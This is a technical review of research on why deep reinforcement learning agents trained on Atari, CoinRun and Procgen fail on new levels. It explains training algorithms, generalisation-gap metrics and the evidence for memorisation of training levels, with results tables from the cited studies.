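# Why game-playing reinforcement learning agents fail outside their training levels: the evidence from CoinRun, Procgen and Atari

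## How game-playing agents are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, so it can learn from raw input such as the pixels of a screen without a programmer first picking out the useful features. Video games have been a standard test for deep reinforcement learning since the early 2010s because a game keeps score, has a clear end, and can be run as many times as the computing budget allows.

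Reinforcement learning agents have matched or beaten human scores on many games, but they often fail on a new level of a game they have mastered, or on the same game with a few details changed. Researchers have several explanations for this, based on experiments that differ a good deal, above all in what changes between training and test. It therefore helps to know how agents are trained and tested before considering the explanations.

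### Learning from the screen

An agent plays a game in a series of time steps. At each step it receives an image of the game's current state, takes one of a fixed set of actions (such as left, jump or fire), and gets back a reward and the next image. A single image leaves out part of the state. For example, one frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. A common fix is to stack the last four frames into one input.

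A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. One playthrough from reset to game over is an episode, and the total reward that the agent collects in it is the return. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of the return during learning,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function predicts this quantity. $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ there. Between the pixels and these outputs the network computes a set of internal features, its representation, and much of the later argument is about what those features contain.

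Two algorithms recur. The deep Q-network, or DQN, learns $Q$. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it on seven Atari games. The network takes the stacked frames and outputs one number per action. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except that with a small probability it acts at random, to keep exploring. Every step of play goes into a large memory, and training draws random samples from that memory, because consecutive frames resemble each other too closely to learn from in order. For each sample the algorithm adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the error

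$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta) \right)^2 .$$

In words, the estimate for this step should match the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state $s'$. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to a second copy of the network, which updates less often to keep training stable. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games and reached over 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half of the games. DQN used the same design and settings for every game but was trained separately on each. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one game could not play another well.

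Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. In the version that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out, an actor chooses the actions and a critic predicts the return. The agent plays for a stretch, and the algorithm then works out an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each action: how much better things went than the critic predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. The danger is overreacting to one batch of play, so PPO limits the incentive for large changes. If $u_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

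$$\min\left( u_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, \hat{A}_t \right),$$

where the clip function holds $u_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2 (a typical setting). Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, pushing it further gains nothing. A small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, the entropy bonus, encourages exploration. Actor and critic can share one network, and when they do, the critic's errors also reshape the features that the actor relies on.

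The networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image, so the same pattern triggers the same response wherever it appears. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) compares Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN. Nature-CNN is its name for the network in the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN, which has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. IMPALA-CNN comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which describes a system for spreading training over many machines. Cobbe and colleagues used only the network from that system. It has 15 convolutional layers with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and so make deep networks easier to train. It has 1.6 million parameters, against 1.2 million for the two-layer network that Espeholt and colleagues also used, and both are tiny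 by today's standards.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built an interface between learning agents and an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. In the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an agent sees a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, chooses from 18 combinations of joystick and button, and usually receives the change in score as its reward. The console draws 60 frames a second, but agents normally choose an action only every four or five frames.

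The Atari benchmark's designers wanted learning methods that worked across many games, so they tuned their methods on five games and then tried them on 50 others. For each new game, they trained a fresh agent and scored it on that same game. This procedure tests whether a learning method carries over to new games, but not whether a trained agent can cope with anything it has not already played.

In almost every Atari game, the emulator starts from the same state, and the same button presses always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore do well by replaying a list of moves without using what is on the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute that does nearly this. It stores every sequence of play it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally making a random move to look for something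 better. The Brute beat DQN on two of five games, including Space Invaders, where it averaged 1,432 points to DQN's 673.

One older precaution was to begin each test episode with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. That shifts the starting point, but the game is deterministic from then on, and in Freeway (a chicken crosses a busy road) the idle steps have no effect at all. Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. At every step there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the emulator repeats the previous action and ignores the new one:

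$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

With the sticky-action probability $\varsigma$ set to 0.25, the Brute's Space Invaders score fell sharply to 148, while DQN's hardly changed, at 687. So DQN was not simply replaying a memorized sequence of actions. This establishes fairly little, though, because sticky actions disturb the timing of play but don't change the game itself.

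The same revision of the ALE also made game modes available, the variants that players of the original console could select with a switch. A mode paired with a difficulty setting is called a flavour. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) counted 414 flavours across 48 games and used them to test zero-shot generalization. They trained DQN on a game's default flavour for 50 million frames, then scored it over 100 episodes of another flavour with no further learning. For comparison, they trained a fresh agent on the new flavour, also for 50 million frames.

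Game designers made the flavours decades ago to entertain people, so no researcher could have designed them to favour a particular method. But games have fewer than ten flavours on average, far too few to train on one large set and hold out another for testing.

### CoinRun and Procgen

CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI, avoids a shortage of levels by generating them. The generator builds each level from a numbered seed. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are $2^{32}$ seeds, a little over four billion. The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with pits, saws and moving enemies in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and the episode ends when the character takes it, dies, or has used up 1,000 steps.

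With that many levels, a proper split between training and test is easy. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply. All of them got 256 million steps. A fresh level, drawn at random from the agent's own set, came up at the start of every training episode. The test was zero-shot, on levels from outside the set, and each score averages 10,000 episodes. They repeated the whole procedure five times with new training sets. (How far the agents fell short on new levels, and how that depended on the size of the set, is the subject of the next section.)

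One game is weak evidence about game-playing in general, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games including CoinRun, which they described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Some closely resemble classic arcade games, such as Chaser (Ms. Pac-Man) and Leaper (Frogger). In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The generator controls the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. Every game uses the same 15 actions and shows the agent a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, so one training program runs on all of them.

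Procgen has a hard and an easy setting, and the generator produces a different distribution of levels for each. The usual protocol for hard mode is 500 training levels and 200 million steps. For easy mode it is 200 levels and 25 million steps, which is attractive mainly because training takes about 3 hours per game on a graphics processor instead of 24. In both modes, agents are tested on the full range of levels. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels for hard mode because agents only begin to generalise near that number, so the benchmark is deliberately difficult.

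Scores from the two versions of CoinRun aren't comparable, because Procgen's version is a good deal harder. It leaves out the two small squares in the corner of the screen that showed the character's speed in the 2019 game. Farebrother and colleagues also used a different algorithm for their Atari flavours, DQN, from the Procgen default, PPO, so differences between Atari and Procgen results can be partly due to the algorithm.

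### Writing down the gap

A single level is what theorists call a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what follows what, and a rule for reward. A game with a level generator is a whole family of these, and the name for the family is a contextual Markov decision process. It consists of a set of contexts (here, the seeds), a probability distribution $p$ over them, and for each seed $c$ an MDP

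$$M_c = (S, A, P_c, r_c, \rho_c, \gamma).$$

All levels share the same states $S$ and actions $A$. The transition rule $P_c$, the reward rule $r_c$ and the starting state $\rho_c$ can depend on the seed, as their subscripts indicate. The agent sees only the screen and never receives the seed.

Now let $J_c(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the training levels. The generalisation gap is the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on held-out levels:

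$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{c_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[ J_c(\pi) \right].$$

(The second term formally includes the training levels too. With billions of seeds, a few hundred make no difference.)

In the 2019 version of CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 levels solved 99.16% of those levels and 80.25% of held-out ones, a gap of 18.91 percentage points. Because the coin always gives the same reward, the share of levels solved and the return measure the same thing.

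A small gap between training and test scores is a good sign only if the scores are good, because an agent that fails on both training and test levels has no gap. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a few Procgen games show small gaps for roughly this reason.

Returns also come in different units from game to game, so Procgen rescales them before averaging:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

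$R_{\max}$ is the best achievable return, or an estimate of it. Cobbe and colleagues found $R_{\min}$ by training an agent with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. The coin is worth 10, so an agent with no visual input still collects it in about half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping a lot. An agent that solves 80% of levels has a raw return of 8 and a normalised return of $(8-5)/(10-5) = 0.6$.

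This floor differs from the random floor, which is the return of an agent that presses buttons uniformly at random. The blindfolded agent can learn during training which fixed patterns of button presses raise its return.

### Three different tests

"Fails to generalise" can refer to at least three experiments, and papers don't always keep them apart.

The standard protocols of CoinRun and Procgen test agents on new levels from the same generator that made the training levels. Training and held-out levels come from one distribution, $p$, so there is no distribution shift, as in the ordinary split between training and test data for an image classifier. An agent that fails this test has learned something that holds in its few hundred training levels but not in the game at large. However, an agent can pass by depending on a cue that predicts reward in every level the generator can make, since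 that cue also predicts reward in the held-out levels.

Changing a game's looks or rules is a real distribution shift, and Atari flavours are the main ready-made source of such changes. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues for sorting work on generalisation by whether the rewards, observations or dynamics of the MDP vary. The scheme is sensible, but flavours are hard to fit into it. Mode 1 of Freeway swaps some cars for buses, adds traffic and speeds it all up, so a lower score can't be attributed to appearance or speed alone. Mode 12 of Breakout changes only one thing, hiding the bricks until the ball hits them, but this removes information that any player would miss, which is why the comparison with a freshly trained agent matters. Some researchers have written adjustable copies of single Atari games, such as Amidar, to vary one element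 at a time.

The remaining test breaks the correlation between a cue and the reward. In standard CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earn the same reward on every level, training or held-out. Standard scores therefore can't be used to determine which goal an agent learned, but moving the coin at test time makes the difference visible. This is also a distribution shift, since the original generator would never produce such a level, but the artwork, controls and rules stay the same. In the edited level, an agent can run, jump and dodge as well as before and still leave the coin behind. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

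There are five possible explanations for the failures, and several could be true together. The most familiar is that agents memorise their training levels. An agent trained for hundreds of millions of steps on a few hundred levels can easily earn reward by recognising each one, but this does not help it on a new level. The second is that agents learn shortcuts, relying on cues on the screen that accompany reward in training but are incidental to the game. The third is that the training levels fit two goals equally well, so the agent has no reason to learn the intended one. The fourth, which is more theoretical, is that a limited set of levels leaves an agent uncertain about any new one, and standard algorithms neglect this uncertainty. Finally, some of the failure may come from how agents are measured, since the choice of score, baseline and test procedure can make the same agent look better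 or worse.

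## The view that agents memorise their training levels

An agent with few training levels plays each one many times. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that their CoinRun agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million of them in 256 million steps. If its episodes were about as long, an agent with only 100 levels would have played each one about 20,000 times. That is enough practice to learn what to do in each level separately, without learning how to play the game in general.

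On this view, agents fail on new levels because of ordinary overfitting. They fit the particular levels they have seen and miss the pattern behind them. The usual remedy for overfitting is more data, so if the view is right, training on enough levels from the generator should close the generalisation gap.

### Playing without looking

The suspicion that agents memorise their training levels started with Atari. The Brute, an algorithm that replays the best sequence of moves it has found so far, shows how much an agent can achieve by memory alone in a game that never varies. In such a game, trying a sequence once is enough to learn its exact score.

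Machado and colleagues cite an earlier test, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. In their own comparison, the Brute scored 6,909 on Asterix, nearly twice DQN's 3,501, but only 1.1 on Freeway, where DQN scored 32.2. Sticky actions cut the Brute's Asterix score to 308, much as they did in Space Invaders.

Neural networks can learn to do the same. Machado and colleagues reprint results from Hausknecht and Stone, who in 2015 evolved networks to play 61 Atari games. Networks that evolved in unvarying games did much worse once the games contained a little randomness. Networks that evolved with some randomness scored lower in the unvarying games but held up better under other conditions. DQN and Rainbow, an extended version of it, seem less affected by randomness. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework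 for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lower both agents' scores somewhat, but that Rainbow still scores higher than DQN.

The test suggests that the standard deep learning agents did not rely much on a memorised list of moves, but they could still have memorised something else.

### Mazes with random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small maze game to find out what else an agent might memorise. Each maze holds five objects. Two add a point each, two subtract a point each, and the fifth, a key, adds 0.1 and ends the episode, so the maximum score is 2.1. An agent that hasn't reached the key within 200 steps loses a point. The mazes come in three kinds: an open room, a larger room with scattered blocks, and a larger room with walls that form tunnels. A numbered seed determines each level, as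 in CoinRun.

One study trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels with an actor-critic algorithm related to PPO. All the agents reached the maximum return on their training levels, but their return on held-out levels ranged from terrible to perfect.

The cleverest part of the study is a version of the game that an agent can master only by memorising. In each training level, every object's reward $r$ changes sign with probability $p$:

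$$r' = \begin{cases} r & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ -r & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

The seed decides the outcome, so a given level always has the same rewards. At $p = 0.5$ an object's appearance gives no clue to its value. The only way to know that the bomb is good in level 37 is to have played level 37 before. The held-out levels keep the normal rewards. These are the returns for convolutional networks in the open room, averaged over the three runs with the best training scores:

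| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: held-out | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

These networks can store the right answers to about 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, and a fair part of the answers to 10,000. Small game-playing networks therefore have the capacity to memorise, but this doesn't show that they do so when they have an alternative. After training on 1,000 mazes with normal rewards, the same kind of network scored 2.0 out of 2.1 on mazes it had never seen. The agents mostly found a simple rule when there was one and they had enough levels to learn it from.

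Zhang and colleagues then tried the standard precautions, sticky actions and random starting positions. Using them during training raised held-out returns a little, but in the open room the agents still fitted the random-reward levels almost perfectly. The precautions were even less useful for detecting memorisation after training. Agents that failed badly on held-out levels still scored highly on their training levels with either precaution or both. Even with stickiness at 0.99, where the game nearly always executes the action the agent chose one frame earlier, training-level scores fell only slightly, because that action is usually still sensible.

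Individual episodes suggest why. One agent had trained on 10 tunnel mazes. In a new maze, it took the nearest object and then bumped around the same corner until time ran out. In a training maze it collected everything efficiently, and it still did so with sticky actions, which pushed it a square off its route now and then. It simply stepped back and carried on. It had probably visited those neighbouring squares in training, because its own choices were partly random. But when the experimenters started it in a distant part of the same maze, it stayed trapped there for all 200 steps. They call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table, meaning a memory of particular levels that tolerates small disturbances. (They picked these episodes as illustrations, so the weight rests on the averages.)

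A second agent had trained on 1,000 mazes with purely random rewards, so it could only memorise which objects to collect. Yet it found its way around a training maze without trouble from a random starting point. It had learned navigation as a general skill and combined it with a memorised list of which objects each maze rewarded. Testing the agent from random starts therefore could not reveal this memorisation.

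DQN's steady Atari scores under sticky actions show that it was not replaying a fixed list of moves, but an agent relying on a soft lookup table would have scored steadily too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reliable test for memorisation is to run agents on levels held out from training.

### Generated arcade levels

At about the same time, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, ran a similar comparison on four games modelled on commercial ones, which are much closer to arcade games than small grid mazes are. Each game came with five human-designed levels, and the team wrote a level generator for each game with difficulty adjustable from 0 to 1.

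The starkest results are from a version of Zelda in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door while enemies roam the dungeon. An agent trained for 60 million steps on a single human-designed level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the four other human-designed levels and two sets of generated ones, its average scores ranged from −0.58 to 0.51. An agent pressing buttons at random scored higher on four of those six tests.

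An agent that had learned nothing should score about the same as one that acts at random. Scoring lower suggests that the agent learned habits that work in one level and do harm in the next, though the differences were all under a point. Training on four levels instead of one helped a bit. Those agents scored around 7 or 8 on each training level and 1.91 on a fifth level they hadn't trained on.

Generating a new level for every episode worked much better. Agents trained for 100 million steps on the hardest generated Zelda levels scored 4.38 out of 6.87 on new levels of the same kind, but only between −0.29 and 2.49 on the human-designed levels.

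The gap between generated and human-designed levels was wider in Frogs, a version of Frogger. Agents trained only on the hardest levels learned nothing, so Justesen and colleagues raised the difficulty by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. The resulting agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five human-designed ones. One of those five has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces, but it is less clear why the agents failed on the other four. In Solarfox, by contrast, the one agent they trained on the hardest generated levels earned a similar share of the available points on most of the human-designed levels as on the generated ones.

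"Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation" describes the Frogs failure as overfitting at a higher level, to the generator rather than to individual levels. That stretches the idea of memorisation quite far. An agent that sees a new level every episode has no particular level to recognise, so it fails here because of distribution shift. Training on more levels from the same generator wouldn't help, because none of them would have a river on the starting row.

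### Counting levels in CoinRun

The studies above used few levels or simple games. CoinRun let Cobbe and colleagues vary the number of training levels over a wide range while keeping everything else fixed. They ran the whole experiment with both Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved and the gap in percentage points.

| Training levels | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: held-out | Gap | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: held-out | Gap |
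|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 |
| 12,000 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 |
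| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 |

Scores vary by about a point between repeats, so gaps of less than one point are within the noise. For IMPALA-CNN, the gap between training and new levels has almost disappeared by 8,000 training levels. The need for so many levels was surprising at the time. An agent that has mastered 100 levels of this simple platform game still fails on a third of new ones.

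The 67% figure probably overstates the agent's ability. A third of CoinRun levels come from the easiest of three difficulty settings, and even the agent that cannot see the screen gets about half the coins in Procgen's harder version.

The table also shows how much of the failure comes from having too few training levels. IMPALA-CNN fails on 33.4% of new levels after training on 100 levels, but on only 1.7% after the same amount of training on an unlimited supply, a reduction of about 95%. Nature-CNN's failure rate drops from 33.2% to 10.0%, a reduction of about 70%, and the remaining failures reflect a network that never quite masters the game. This is the best single piece of evidence for the memorisation view, because only the number of training levels changed.

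The number of levels needed depends heavily on the game. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games, both of which require the agent to remember where it has been, so they gave IMPALA-CNN an extra layer that carries information from one step to the next (an LSTM).

In RandomMazes, the agent sees only a 9-by-9 patch around itself and must find the goal in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells. Agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92.1% of the training mazes and 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, enough to close the gap between training and new levels in CoinRun, the gap in RandomMazes was still 11.7 points. It fell below one point only with 64,000 levels.

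CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over a larger level. Each coin earns a point, and collecting all of them earns nine more. After 2 billion steps, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 6,400 levels averaged 11.7 on their training levels and 11.4 on new ones.

The RandomMazes generator can make astronomically many large mazes, and 64,000 training levels are a tiny sample of them. An agent trained on that many solves 97.7% of new mazes, so it can't be looking up whole mazes it has seen before, except perhaps the very smallest.

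### Procgen and the fixed sequence

Procgen extended the study of how the number of training levels affects generalisation to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and repeated every run with four random seeds. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

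Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid tasks, while Procgen games needed more than 10,000, and attributes the difference to Procgen's greater variety. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2018) likewise found good generalisation once the training data were diverse enough, in simulated control tasks where the agent outputs continuous quantities instead of button presses. It also found that agents overfitted more when their observations came from natural images.

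The prediction has also held up in a recent test with a different design. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan, where an agent combines objects in the right order to make a target object. They trained agents on one set of tasks, switched them to another, and measured the change in success rate at the switch:

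$$\Delta_2 = S_{\text{start}}(d_2) - S_{\text{end}}(d_1).$$

Here $d_1$ is the first set, $d_2$ the second, and $S$ the success rate. A value of −0.5 means that success dropped by 50 percentage points as soon as the tasks changed. In one experiment the sets differed only in their map layouts, and $d_2$ contained 10,000 new ones. The more layouts $d_1$ contained, the closer $\Delta_2$ came to zero, both for PPO and for a method that learns $Q$ as DQN does. The same happened when the objects or the structure of the recipes varied instead. In a continuous control task, raising the number of training tasks from 1 to 1,000 only shrank the drop from about 0.95 to about 0.5, so agents still failed on many new tasks.

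Results from varying the number of training levels apply to games with a level generator. To connect these results to Atari, Cobbe and colleagues made Procgen behave more like an Atari game. They put the levels in a fixed order rather than drawing one at random for each episode. The agent always started on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and returned to the first when it failed. At test time, the levels came in random sequences.

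In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves seemed to show good progress. On random sequences of levels, they scored so poorly that Cobbe and colleagues concluded the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A researcher who saw only the training curve, as Atari researchers usually did, would have reported success.

The experiment is a fair reason to be cautious about Atari scores, but it doesn't show how much of the poor generalisation came from the fixed order of the levels and how much from their small number. Agents rarely got past the 20th level, so they trained on at most about 20 levels, and mostly on the first few. Twenty levels in random order would presumably have produced poor generalisation too. Separating the two effects would require a control group trained on the same 20 levels in shuffled order. Applying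 the result to Atari is also an argument by analogy, because most Atari games have no held-out levels on which to test it.

### Is spare capacity the cause?

The evidence goes against one natural version of the memorisation view, that networks memorise because they have more parameters than the game requires. On this version, a smaller network would have to learn general rules because it would lack the capacity to memorise the levels.

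In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues compared Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN at its normal width and at two and four times that width. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The wider networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, scored better on held-out levels. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. In CoinRun, a deeper and wider version of IMPALA-CNN also beat the original, although enlarging it further brought diminishing returns.

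The CoinRun table suggests that the bigger network, IMPALA-CNN, generalises better as well as playing better overall. With 4,000 training levels, it solved 97.7% of them, against 90.2% for Nature-CNN, and the gap between its training and held-out scores was much smaller (1.8 points against 11.8). With 100 levels, the two networks did equally badly. IMPALA-CNN therefore can't make up for a severe shortage of levels, but it needs far fewer of them than Nature-CNN does to generalise.

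The maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues separate memory from generalisation more cleanly, and the networks that memorised best also generalised best. The experiments compared ordinary convolutional networks, larger convolutional networks, and densely connected networks, which are not built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. On 10,000 levels with random rewards, where a high training return requires memory, the large convolutional networks did best, scoring 1.6 points, against 1.3 for the dense networks and 1.2 for the ordinary convolutional ones. After training on 100 normal levels, the large convolutional networks also did best on held-out levels, scoring 1.4 points, against 1.2 for the ordinary ones and 0.9 for the dense ones.

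Zhang and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage on new levels to the match between network and game. A diamond in a normal maze is worth the same wherever it appears, and a convolutional network treats it accordingly. With random rewards, the diamond's value is no longer consistent, and the agent loses its advantage on new levels.

More recent work on Procgen supports the idea that design matters more than size. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) started from a programming mistake that shrank one layer of IMPALA-CNN to a tiny fraction of its size, yet the agent still played well. That layer normally receives every feature at every screen position, and in a double-width network it holds nearly 73% of the parameters. They put an averaging step in front of it, so that it receives only each feature's average strength across the screen. At its largest, the modified network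 had 35% fewer parameters than IMPALA-CNN and scored 17% higher on held-out levels.

The smaller, modified network did better, but having fewer parameters doesn't seem to be the reason, since widening it improved its held-out scores further. The 35% therefore may not support the capacity explanation. The gains were largest in games where the view isn't centred on the player's character, which fits the explanation that averaging makes the network less sensitive to where things are.

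In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) then gave both networks sharper images of the same games. With 200 training levels on the easy setting, most agents reached normalised returns of about 0.9 on those levels. On held-out levels, a wide network with the averaging step and 112-by-112-pixel images did best, at 0.674. IMPALA-CNN scored at most 0.527 across the sizes and resolutions they tried.

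All of these agents trained on 200 levels and reached similar training scores, but their held-out scores differed considerably. The number of levels therefore isn't the only thing that determines how much an agent learns from them, although it does matter. Even at the best setting, the gap was more than 0.2, so the problem remains in 2026.

The learning signal seems to matter as well. *Latent learning* (2025) trained agents in a grid world by reinforcement learning and by imitating an expert, using 3,072 maps for reinforcement learning and 100 for imitation. With only 100 maps, the reinforcement learning agents did much worse on the tests of generalisation. The two set-ups also presented the world to the network in different formats, so the learning signal was not the only difference between them, and the paper leaves the cause unresolved.

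### When more levels make training easier

In many Procgen games, training return rises with the number of levels once the set is large enough. Similarly, the training score in RandomMazes rose from 92.1% on 1,000 levels to 99.2% on 16,000. This fits badly with a simple picture of memorisation, in which more levels should lower training scores because agents have more to memorise in the same number of steps. Nature-CNN's training score in CoinRun does fall at first, from 99.5% on 100 levels to 88.9% on 8,000.

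Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on easy levels helps it with harder ones. A larger training set contains more intermediate levels between the easy and the hard. The explanation only works if skills carry over from one training level to another, so agents trained on many levels must be learning something more general than the answers to each level.

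In each of eight games, including CoinRun and Maze, an agent trained only on one hard level had an average return of zero after 200 million steps. Random play almost never reaches the reward on these levels, so the agents had no success to memorise.

In CoinRun-Platforms, training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. A plausible explanation is that agents can memorise 100 levels and can learn general skills from hundreds of thousands, but 1,600 is too many to memorise and too few to learn general skills from. The return on new levels supports this, since it rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9.

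### What a gap leaves open

The level-count experiments show that agents trained on few levels learn things that hold only for those levels. They provide much less evidence about what those things are, and there are at least three candidates.

An agent might memorise actions, such as a route through a particular maze. The agent that got trapped when it started in the wrong corner is a good example. It might instead memorise values. Some levels are longer or more generous than others, so recognising the level improves the critic's predictions even if the actor is playing by general rules. Or the network might compute features that distinguish its training levels from one another and describe new levels badly, in which case even a sensible rule for choosing actions would receive poor information. (Whether this last thing happens is a question for a later section.)

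In Banyan, Seth and colleagues measured the error in their $Q$-learning agents' value predictions on the first data after the switch to new tasks. Agents with more varied training started with smaller errors. Seth and colleagues suspect that variety improves the network's representation, which in turn improves the predictions. But these agents choose their actions from their value predictions, so the experiment can't show whether bad values, bad features or both caused the drop in success.

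The level-count curves are also hard to interpret, because the memorisation view is not the only one that predicts a smaller gap with more training levels. Suppose an agent never recognises any level and relies on some visual cue that happens to accompany safe ground in its 500 training levels. In 50,000 levels the cue would no longer reliably accompany safe ground, the agent would have to find something better, and the curve would look the same. More training levels also make it more likely that a new level resembles an old one, so even a lookup table that matched levels approximately would do better on held-out levels. The random-reward mazes, which have no equivalent in CoinRun or Procgen, avoid this ambiguity because an agent can get reward there only by recognising the level.

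There is good evidence that training on too few levels helps cause the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. Memorisation is one explanation of how this happens, but researchers sometimes treat the two claims as the same.

Adding levels from a generator can only fix failures on levels that the generator could have made. The Frogs agents trained on a new level in every episode but won none of the human-designed levels. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN agents trained on unlimited levels have no fixed set to memorise, and they solve 98.3% of new levels. If someone moves the coin and such an agent runs past it, memorised levels can't be the reason.

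## The view that agents learn shortcuts: the Atari evidence

According to the shortcut view, agents fail because their representations track incidental details of the game, such as the colour of an object or the position of an enemy, so their policies fail when those details change, no matter how many levels they have practised on.

Most Atari games look the same and start the same way every time, so an agent has many details it can depend on. In 2017 Kansky and colleagues made an early argument that agents do this, using altered versions of Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Their system, Schema Networks, learned a causal model of how the game's objects affect one another and could play altered versions with no further learning. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite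 the result as evidence that a learning agent can handle unfamiliar situations if it has a suitable representation. They add that nobody had shown the same for deep reinforcement learning agents that learn from pixels.

### Small changes to familiar games

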